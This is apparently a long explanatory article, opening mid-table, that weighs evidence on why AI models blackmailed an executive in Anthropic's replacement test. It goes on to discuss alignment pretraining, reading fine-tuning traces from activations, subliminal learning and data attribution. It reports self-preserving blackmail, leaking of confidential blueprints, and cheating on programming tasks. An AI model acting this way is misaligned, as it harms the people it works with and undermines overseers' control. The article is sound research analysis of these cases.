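| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
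| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

All these companies train on large amounts of web text, so all the models have probably learned from stories about evil AI. The stories alone cannot explain why one model blackmailed Johnson in 96 runs and another in none. Some other difference must also matter, such as post-training or general ability. The same reasoning counted against the Markdown theory of em dashes.

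Self-preservation cannot explain everything the models did either. In a related test, a model could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival that shared the model's goals. Claude Opus 4 leaked them in 57% of runs, even though the emails in the test guaranteed that nobody would shut it down.

### How Anthropic worded its explanation

Euronews (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement, which calls "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" the original source of the behaviour. Anthropic introduced this claim with "We believe", but some news reports were less cautious. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), omits this qualification, although the article says the explanation may be incomplete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026)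 uses the phrase "primarily the result". Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports more cautiously that such text appears to have contributed.

The statement accompanied two blog posts with nearly the same title. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, written for the general public, says the behaviour came from the pretrained model and that post-training did not discourage it enough. It does not mention text about evil AI.

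The longer, technical post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), does, but more carefully. It says that Claude "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories", meaning general expectations of how an AI behaves, not blackmail specifically. Its main conclusion is that Claude's safety training had a gap, where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It presents science fiction only as the likely source of what the model fell back on.

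Futurism's *Blame Game* accuses Anthropic of blaming the internet for its own product's behaviour. This criticism applies less to the technical post than to the short statement, because the post assigns much of the responsibility to Anthropic's own training.

### Three hypotheses

Kutasov and colleagues began with three possible explanations:

1. Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded misconduct.
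2. Other training, such as training to improve the model's abilities, had produced misconduct as a side effect.
3. The safety training did not cover this kind of situation, so Claude behaved as pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

They think the third is largely responsible. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model only talked to a user. In the blackmail test, the model instead acts by itself, reading and sending email. The researchers suggest that Claude treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continues it the way stories about AI usually go.

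In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The researchers infer that the safety training is partly tied to the character called Claude, so a different name weakens its effect. The AI in the original blackmail test is called Alex.

This supports the idea of a gap, but misconduct was still quite common under the name Claude. The result also doesn't show what the model falls back on. Thomason requires a source language to have had the feature before the contact, and the parallel question here is whether stories about evil AI contained this kind of blackmail. Evil computers in fiction lie and kill, as HAL 9000 does in *2001*, but nobody has shown that they often threaten to expose an affair. That plot is at least as familiar from thrillers about people.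 A model could have learned from those how a cornered character uses a damaging secret, and in that case changing the name would have had the same effect.

An earlier result also seems to count against the idea that the model was acting out a dramatic story. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. The model blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it called the situation real, and in 6.5% of those in which it called it a test. If it had been knowingly playing a part in a story, one might expect more blackmail in the runs it called a test. But a test is not the same as a story, a model can continue a story without describing it as one, and its stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

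The evidence against the first two hypotheses comes from reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a small Claude model with rewards for avoiding harm. Misconduct fell, even in the version without special preparation. According to Anthropic's public post, however, the rate of blackmail and similar acts fell only slightly in a run of this kind and soon levelled off.

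This is reasonable evidence against the first hypothesis, since training meant to encourage good behaviour did not make the model worse. It is weaker evidence against the second, because the experiment used only tasks aimed at harmlessness and so could not detect a side effect of rewards for, say, finishing programming tasks by any means. As in the goblin case, a reward can change behaviour in settings far from the one where developers apply it.

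### Stories about good AIs

The researchers next tried to change what the model had learned in pretraining. They had a base model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories was meant to be about blackmail or the other tests. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary conversations, so that it could work as a chatbot. This model misbehaved significantly less than a comparison model trained only on the conversations.

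Larger collections had a larger effect. The team had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents discussing the constitution. A collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A well-made collection that emphasised stories reduced it from 65% to 19%.

Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, while a narrator described its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on mental health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

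The improvement also lasted. Kutasov and colleagues compared the small model with three versions that they had first trained on documents about the constitution. The versions that had behaved better before reinforcement learning still behaved better after it. If post-training had erased the documents' effect, text from pretraining would be an unlikely explanation for how a finished model behaves.

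These results show that text resembling pretraining data can change how often a Claude model blackmails someone. That makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible, but the results don't show which text produced the original tendency.

### A remedy is not a cause

Suppose, as a crude simplification, that a model facing the blackmail test imitates a random one of 100 characters from its training data, 65 of whom would resort to blackmail. If developers add 242 characters who would not, the rate falls to 65 out of 342, or 19%. It would fall by the same amount whether the original 65 were evil computers, gangsters or crooked politicians, so only removing the evil computers could show whether they were responsible.

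Kutasov and colleagues report no experiment of that kind. They started from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them, all of which had already been pretrained. They added text and changed the post-training, but did not train any Claude model without the suspected stories. They also don't report a comparison with the same amount of fiction about kind people, which would have shown whether the improvement depended on the characters being AIs.

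Anthropic pretrained both models before it published the blackmail experiment, so neither could have learned the scenario from reports about it.

Other remedies worked without stories. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model is never in danger and takes no action. Training on three million tokens of this data reduced the average rate of misconduct from 22% to about 1% across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

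If a successful remedy identified the cause, we would infer from this result that Claude blackmailed Johnson because it had seen too little good advice, and from the experiment with stories that it had seen too few good AIs. Both explanations could be partly right, but we can't tell from the remedies alone how much each contributed.

The quality of the training examples also mattered. The researchers also trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation very similar to those in the tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In the advice experiment, the rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. A weak result from one set of examples therefore doesn't show that such examples address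 the wrong cause, because better ones might have worked.

The later Claude models can't settle the question either. According to Anthropic, every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has completely avoided blackmail in the test. But Anthropic added the new documents and also changed its training data, reinforcement learning tasks and rewards. It had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed anyone as a result, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in less similar situations.

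There is good evidence that the gap in safety training was a cause of the blackmail, because the model behaved differently once the researchers filled the gap. Getting equivalent evidence about stories of evil AI would require a model trained without those stories.

### Small models with and without text about AI

The idea that warnings about AI might be self-fulfilling is older than Anthropic's statement. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alex Turner argued that a model trained to predict essays about AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt those goals, and he called for experiments.

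*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then trained on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. The first model had the ordinary data. For the second, the researchers filtered out most text about AI. The other two had the ordinary data plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

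To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents described AIs in the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook. The researchers wrote no documents for these held-out questions, to check whether the effects spread beyond situations the models had seen.

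The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last two columns are for post-trained models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
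| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Filtering reduced bad choices from 45% to 31% on the article questions and from 40% to 22% on the held-out ones. Anthropic's experiments lack this comparison because they added corrective text instead of removing the suspected text. The filtering result is the best available evidence that ordinary writing about AI can make a model behave worse.

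However, the difference is based on only one training run per model. The published margins of error cover changes in the wording and order of the questions, not variation between runs. A model that answered at random would choose the bad action half the time, so even the model trained on ordinary data slightly favoured good behaviour. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer because it was listed first or second. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so this tendency moves a model's score towards 50%. Part of the gap between the two models may therefore be unrelated to what they had learned about AI.

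The good examples had the largest effect, reducing bad choices from 45% to 9%. The model had seen an average of about 2,800 documents for each article question, so it might have reached this score just by learning the answers. The fall from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions is more impressive, although those questions had the same format and covered similar dangers.

Examples of bad AIs spread throughout training had a much smaller effect. They raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% on the article questions and made no real difference on the held-out ones. If training on these examples led a model to predict that AIs in general are bad, the rate should have risen on the held-out questions too.

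The held-out rate did rise when the researchers added the bad examples only late in training. It reached 60%, or 68% when the examples came in a short final stage after midtraining. So bad examples can have a general effect, depending on when the model sees them. It is unclear why the timing matters. The model that saw bad examples throughout training improved sharply at the start of midtraining, even though it was still seeing more of them, and the researchers could not explain why.

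An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* shows how much this timing matters. It reported that bad examples raised the rate on the article questions from 41% to 61%, but the researchers had added those examples only during midtraining. They also found that further training on harmless tasks made some models return to their earlier misconduct. This effect disappeared when they repeated the training with far more data, and they concluded that they had mostly been "reading tea leaves".

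### What the filter removed

The filter covered much more than the stories about evil AI in Anthropic's explanation. It rejected any document that named a fictional machine such as HAL 9000 or Skynet, and any that mentioned an AI company, an AI safety organisation or a technical term such as "transformer". It also rejected documents that combined a word such as "robot" or "AI" with a negative one such as "dangerous" or "kills".

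Tice and colleagues deliberately designed the filter to remove too much rather than leave text about bad AIs behind. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with random documents from the rest. The most common triggers included machine learning terms and the combination of "agents" and "risk", which could also occur in an article about insurance. One rejected document was a news report on a public meeting about military uses of AI. Another was a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on networking.

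The filtered model was therefore trained on less science fiction, but also on less news, software documentation and research on AI safety. Its better behaviour could come from the reduction in any of these, or from the extra copies of other text. The experiment supports the claim that text about AI affects behaviour, but not the narrower claim that fiction does, let alone fiction about AIs that want to survive.

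The team tested fiction separately, but only as a remedy. They rewrote thousands of out-of-copyright stories, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a kind, dependable AI companion, and added them to a filtered model's midtraining. These stories were far less effective than the documents written for the test questions. The researchers suggest this is because most of a novel is plot and scenery, or because small models cannot apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision. Kutasov and colleagues had better results with stories, but their models were more capable and their stories followed Claude's constitution.

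Removing bad text helped only a little once a model had good examples, which suggests that bad text wasn't the main problem. After post-training, a model trained on filtered data with good examples throughout chose the bad action in 7.3% of the article questions, compared with 9.3% for the model that had good examples and unfiltered data.

### After post-training

Claude has been through post-training, so the most relevant results are those for models that have too. Tice and colleagues trained all their models on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the filtered model still had a modest advantage over the model with ordinary data (27.7% to 33.5%), and the model with good examples still had a large advantage.

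However, the model that saw bad examples throughout training ended up better than the model with ordinary data, at 20.9%. On the held-out questions, its rate was less than half the other model's. The researchers suggest that a model that learns early to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Models that saw the bad examples late remained worse than the ordinary-data model.

This complicates the argument about Claude. Stories about evil AI are all over the web, so they appear throughout a model's pretraining, much as the bad examples did for the better-behaved model. But developers' later training data may also include such stories, and the study's invented documents were not ordinary fiction. The study therefore doesn't predict whether Claude would have behaved better or worse without the stories.

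### From small models to Claude

*Alignment Pretraining*, which appeared at ICML 2026, a top machine learning conference, studied models that differ from Claude in several ways. They are far less capable than leading models. They chose between two written options, whereas Claude had to find the compromising email, see how to use it and write the threat. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models could not have done such a task. They also trained the models without reinforcement learning, which is a large part of how models like Claude are trained.

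OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, comes closer to Claude's situation. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples and another on the same amount of bad ones. A third copy received neither. They then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, without any safety training.

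On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic tests, the order mostly disappeared. When they worked as agents, such as on programming tasks that they could complete only by cheating, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

OpenAI also ran a version of the blackmail test. The model trained on good examples behaved best, as Anthropic's explanation would predict. But the model trained on bad examples also did substantially better than the one trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that any documents about AI misconduct may make the issue more prominent to a model, however the AIs in them behave. It also suggests that the documents may have made the models better at noticing that they were being tested.

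This is evidence against the simplest version of Anthropic's explanation, in which more text about bad AIs leads to more blackmail, but it doesn't refute it. All three copies had already learned from the web in pretraining, so the experiment shows the effect of adding more text about bad AIs but doesn't show how a model would behave if it had never seen any. The added documents also discussed the AIs' choices explicitly, which most science fiction does not.

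Some people who write about dangerous AI had rejected the idea before Anthropic's statement. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario about an AI that escapes human control. Tice and colleagues used the scenario as one of the sources for their questions. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents that described Claude as a habitual cheat. Claude then cheated more, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

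A reader replied in the comments that a model may still fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training did not cover. This is essentially Kutasov and colleagues' third hypothesis, and the blackmail test was such a situation. The two positions are compatible, because post-training may determine how a model behaves in the situations it covers while pretraining shapes its behaviour elsewhere.

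Removing text from the training data may be a poor test of whether stories about evil AI led Claude to blackmail. The blog post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (the term means fiction that makes itself true) weakly favours removing stories such as Skynet's from pretraining, but not removing essays that explain why an AI with almost any goal might seek power. The post argues that removing those essays probably wouldn't achieve much, because related principles occur in so much other writing. A model could learn from history or crime fiction that knowing someone's secret gives a person leverage over them. A Claude trained without stories about evil AI might therefore still have worked out how to use Kyle Johnson's emails for blackmail.

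## Recovering known fine-tuning data from a model's activations

Anthropic never trained a Claude without stories about evil AI, so nobody can check whether the company's explanation is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the hidden data themselves. They take a finished model, train it a little further on a small collection of text (fine-tuning), and then test whether someone who has not seen the text can work out what was in it.

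*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that when fine-tuning is narrow, meaning that all the training text concerns one subject, the data can often be recovered from the model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, and they contain traces of the fine-tuning even when that text is unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

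### Subtracting one model from another

The researchers gave the original model and its fine-tuned version the same 10,000 passages of random web text. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of activations for every token. For the first five tokens of each passage, the researchers took the lists from the middle layer, subtracted the original model's numbers from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the results. For the token in position *j*, the average difference is

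d(j) = (1/N) × Σ [f(x, j) − b(x, j)]

Here N is the number of passages, f(x, j) is the fine-tuned model's list of activations at position *j* of passage *x*, b(x, j) is the original model's list, and the sum is over all passages.

Real lists are long, but three numbers can show why averaging helps. Suppose the difference is (0.6, −0.2, 1.0) for a passage about football and (0.4, 0.2, 1.0) for one about tax. The average is (0.5, 0, 1.0). The second number cancels out because it fell for one passage and rose equally for the other, while the third remains at 1.0 because it rose by that amount both times.

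The team used a technique called Patchscope to translate the average difference into words. They gave the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats each of its words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. They then replaced the activations at the question mark with a multiple of the average difference. The model tends to continue the pattern, so it produces words that correspond to the inserted activations. The choice of words in the prompt affected the results, so the team used three prompts and kept only the tokens that all three produced.

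They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average difference to its activations at every token, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed. They did this while the model answered ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and they chose the largest multiple at which the answers still made sense.

### False advice about cakes

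In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, on invented documents with bad baking advice. The documents recommended baking at 450°F, using butter straight from the freezer, adding a quarter cup of vanilla extract and cooling the hot cake in the freezer.

Patchscope's most probable token on unrelated web text was "Culinary", at 52%, followed by the Korean word for "you", at 40%. "Masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" came next but were much less probable. With steering, the model answered the request for a joke with a text that began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

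From evidence like this, an AI agent concluded that the fine-tuning had taught the model to give technical cooking instructions with an emphasis on scientific terms. Its answer scored 3 out of 5. The agent had identified the subject and some of the style, but the published extract of its answer doesn't mention frozen butter or suggest that the advice in the fine-tuning data was wrong.

### How often the agent was right

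Minder and colleagues tested 33 models fine-tuned from seven originals with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats.

The agent, which ran on GPT-5, received the tokens and the steered answers, and could also ask the original and fine-tuned models five questions. A comparison agent had no information from the activations but could ask 50 questions. Another AI model, which was given the correct answers, graded both agents from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad subject. For the models with false facts, a grade of 4 required stating about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly.

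| Evidence available to the agent | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and five questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activations only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no activations | 39% | 1% |

Access to the activations therefore made the agent more than twice as successful at finding the broad subject. The researchers report that it was over 30 times as successful at finding specific details, but that ratio is fragile because the rival agent almost never succeeded. When they repeated the test once with a weaker model as the agent, the success rates for details were 60% with access and 6% without, a ratio of 10.

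### Mixing in ordinary text

The trace seems to be a by-product of repetition. If every document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better with a constant bias towards cakes, which is present even at the start of a passage about football. To check this, the researchers replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, so the bias had been making those predictions worse.

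A constant bias in the activations is less useful when the training data covers many subjects. The team kept the 40,000 invented documents and mixed in ordinary web text. As few as 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of invented and ordinary text, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models trained on harmful advice kept more of their trace after similar mixing.

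The ordinary text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, but much less in two of the three models than in the third. A model can therefore keep much of what it learned from a set of documents after the readable trace in its activations has gone. Even if a model's activations reveal nothing about cakes, its training data may still have included documents about them.

The trace depends heavily on repetition, so success with narrowly fine-tuned models is weak evidence about ordinary training, which covers a huge range of subjects. Minder and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of three models and found almost no readable trace of the post-training. The exception was one token position in Qwen3 1.7B, where seven Chinese phrases appeared, including "on this basis" and "under the condition". These might reflect the chat data, but the researchers could not tell without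 seeing it.

### The need for an earlier model

The method also requires a version of the model from before fine-tuning. This earlier version plays the same role as Latin, a recorded ancestor, in the study of Sardinian. When the researchers applied Patchscope to the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the earlier version's activations, they generally found far fewer relevant words.

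The earlier version does not have to be the model's immediate predecessor. For ten of the models fine-tuned on false facts, the team subtracted the activations of the base model instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then also included the effects of all the post-training, but the narrow data, which came last, still had the largest effect, and the agent's grades did not change significantly.

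Outsiders can download the base model for some systems, such as DeepSeek V3, but not for GPT-5 or Claude, whose activations they also cannot see. Pretraining data is hard to recover even from open models, because the only version of the model before pretraining has random weights. Subtracting that version's activations would leave everything the model had learned from trillions of tokens, with no obvious way to separate one source from another.

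When an earlier version of the model exists, it also supports a causal claim about the extra data, because it shows how the fine-tuned model would have behaved without that data. Comparing the two models doesn't reveal which of the documents mattered, however.

### Twelve correct identifications

A trace can also identify the training data without producing readable words. *The Illusion of Expertise* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that process both images and text with versions fine-tuned on medical images, pictures of food, or remote sensing images (images of the Earth taken from above). The difference in activations was about as large when the researchers replaced the image with a blank one, so it did not depend on the image's content.

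They collected twelve such differences, four for each domain, from runs with different random seeds. They set aside the three from one seed, averaged the others within each domain, and assigned each of the three to the domain whose average it most resembled. They repeated this for every seed and identified the domain correctly in all 12 cases. They identified it in none using readable tokens alone, and in 7 using both kinds of evidence.

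Someone guessing at random would get all twelve right about once in 530,000 attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the sample is small, and the four differences from each domain reflect the same kind of data, so they are not independent discoveries. The method could also return only three answers, so it would have assigned a model fine-tuned on legal contracts to medicine, food or remote sensing. An outsider could use it only with labelled examples from every kind of data they suspected.

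Minder and colleagues had tried their own method on published models for the same three domains and found hardly any readable trace. The two results are compatible because the activations may contain information that nobody can put into words without labelled examples.

This may also explain why the two teams disagree about mixing. When Zeng and colleagues replaced half of the medical examples with general ones, the difference shrank by only 5%. They measured the size of the difference, whereas Minder and colleagues mainly measured how much anyone could learn from it.

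Developers can shrink the trace more directly. Zeng and colleagues added a penalty during training that kept the model's average activations in one layer close to the original model's. In the medical model, this reduced the difference in that layer from 25.77 to 0.71 without lowering its scores on general tests, although a trace could remain in other layers.

### Subliminal learning

One of the 33 models that Minder and colleagues studied had learned a preference for cats from text that contained only numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

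*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a hidden instruction that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on thousands of the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

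The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), the original model named a cat in 8% of its answers when asked about an animal it loved, compared with 42% for students of a teacher model that favoured cats.

The hidden instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. Earlier researchers found that the effect depends mostly on a few positions in the sequences, where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction works much like adding a fixed list of numbers to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns from those positions to make a similar addition to its own. This would explain why subtracting activations reveals the preference, and may help explain why the teacher and student have to start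 from the same model.

### Does the effect depend on the fine-tuning method?

Many experiments with open models do not adjust all of a model's numbers. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original table of numbers, W₀, unchanged and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B is a tall table with *r* columns, A is a wide table with *r* rows, and α controls the strength of the correction. The rank, *r*, limits how complex the correction can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

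Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. In one experiment, the original model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. Students of a teacher model that preferred wolves did so 1.0% of the time at LoRA rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning for every animal tested.

It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. When the researchers trained and tested a student with a prompt beginning "You are ChatGPT", it named a wolf 97.9% of the time. When they tested the same student with the standard prompt for Qwen, the model it was built from, it did so 0.9% of the time. An outsider who tried only the second prompt would have missed the preference.

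Amjith and colleagues used a different measure and found a more consistent effect with LoRA at rank 8. In 53 of 56 students, activations for unrelated images had moved towards those for images of the teacher's favourite thing, such as a cat.

The amount of data may matter as much as the method. Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 sequences, while Amjith and colleagues used 100,000. When Amjith and colleagues increased the number from 10,000 to 100,000, the average shift for animals and colours became almost seven times as large. Full fine-tuning might therefore still produce the effect, but need more data to do so. A fair comparison would vary both the method and the amount of data.

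Many other studies cannot settle the question because they use LoRA at a single low rank. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), for example, uses rank 8 for all three models. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results by fine-tuning GPT models through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not disclose which method the service uses.

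### From a preference back to the data

A causal claim that the numbers in the fine-tuning data made the student model prefer cats would be right, even though searching that data for "cat" would find nothing. Someone who knew only about the preference would probably make a presence claim instead, guessing that the data had a lot of text about cats, and would be wrong. Thomason similarly says that a lack of loanwords does not rule out contact between languages.

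Reading the activations does not solve this problem. In the cat-loving model, Minder and colleagues found the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Their agent concluded that the fine-tuning was for "cat- and pet-centered content" and received 5 out of 5, because it was marked only on whether it had recognised a learned love of a particular animal. It had identified the preference correctly, but the training text was all numbers. The method detects what a model has learned, which may differ from what the training data was about.

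The student's preference may not even match the teacher's. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats, and these students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, nearly as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. But students named the colour crimson as their favourite in 65% of answers when their teacher loved it and only 3% when their teacher hated it.

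Related preferences can also change. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that training a student on numbers from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". They compared 30 possible answers in each of 900 cases, and in 678 cases another answer gained more than the teacher's preference. The teacher's preference still came first in about 25% of cases, compared with the 3% expected by chance, so the student's answers are real but imprecise evidence about the teacher.

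*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on data from a neutral teacher also changed their preferences unexpectedly, though the average change was larger when the teacher had a preference. Without a neutral comparison, nobody could tell whether a particular student's change came from its teacher's preference. The paper also found that rewording the teacher's output often failed to stop a preference from passing to the student.

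These results bear on OpenAI's attempt to remove ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins by filtering out training examples that contained creature words. If a model with that habit wrote some of the remaining examples, and the new model started from the same base, those examples could in principle pass on the habit without containing the word. There is no evidence that this happened, but a search for "goblin" could not rule it out. OpenAI would need to train a comparison model without those examples or use attribution methods that work with the data itself.

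## What a claim about unseen training data has to show

Attribution methods estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to something a model does. They need the data itself, so outsiders can rarely use them on commercial models. But they show how hard it is to prove a causal claim even with all the training data.

### With full access to the data

The effect of a document on a model's behaviour is the difference between training with it and training without it. If D is the training data, z is one document, and B(D) is how often models trained on D show the behaviour, then

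effect of z = B(D) − B(D without z)

B is an average over several training runs, because two models trained on the same data still differ slightly by chance.

Researchers can measure this difference directly by retraining the model, but that usually takes too much computation. Training the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models took 2.1 million Nvidia chip-hours, so retraining it once for each of 1,000 documents would take about 2.1 billion.

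Removing documents one at a time can also miss a real cause. If a model learned a poem from 100 web pages, removing any one page may have no effect, but removing all 100 would stop the model from reciting the poem. Researchers therefore have to decide which documents to remove together, such as every copy of a poem or every story about evil AI.

An influence function estimates the result of retraining without actually doing it. For a training document z and a text t that shows the behaviour, such as an answer about goblins, the influence is

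I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would change as each of the model's numbers rose. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast the gradient would change as each number rose, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The result estimates how the loss on t would change if z counted for slightly more in training. A negative result means that z makes the model more likely to write t.

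Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (2, 0) for z and (1, 3) for t. If H makes no adjustment, the influence is −(2 × 1 + 0 × 3) = −2, so giving z more weight in training lowers the loss on t. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter, training moves that parameter a quarter as far, and the influence is −0.5.

A real model has billions of parameters, so H would have billions of rows and columns, and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also describes only a small adjustment to a finished model, whereas removing a document from the start of training could change what the model learns from everything that follows.

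Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, accept that influence scores do not prove causation and use them to choose which training samples to test. They studied induction heads, components that make a model more likely to predict "B" after "A" if "A B" occurred earlier in the text. They scored training samples for their influence on these heads in four small models, then repeated part of the training with some of the highest-scoring samples removed or duplicated. The heads developed later when samples were removed and sooner when they were duplicated. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect.

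Many of the influential samples were computer code, tables and junk such as "AczgAczgAczg". These samples affected how quickly the heads formed, but the heads eventually became about as strong without them. In one test, the heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95% of all samples during the key period. Chen and colleagues attribute the heads themselves to the training data as a whole.

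A simpler method is to search the training data for text that resembles the model's output. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, did this for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public pretraining data. They compared passages by meaning because a search for matching words misses paraphrases. Their search required about 20 terabytes of files.

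Training data contains so much text that almost any passage will have a close match in it. Davydov and colleagues therefore ran the same search on human writing that was not in the training data, and divided the models' similarity scores by the typical human score. When SmolLM models continued an existing text, the ratio was about 1, so their writing was no closer to the training data than the human writing. Their writing was closer when they had no text to continue.

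Anyone who matches a chatbot's phrase to a web page needs a similar baseline. Even an exact match in the training data would support only the claim that the phrase was in the data.

### Twelve methods that disagree

The choice of attribution method would matter less if different methods picked out the same documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods from four families. Four used gradients, including one based on influence functions. Three compared the model's internal states, two used separate programs that represent meaning as numbers, and three measured shared words. The comparison did not include retraining.

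They fine-tuned seven models on each of five collections of text, producing 35 models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they took pairs of training documents and checked whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method compared words and the other compared meanings. The full rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with those from the programs that compared meanings.

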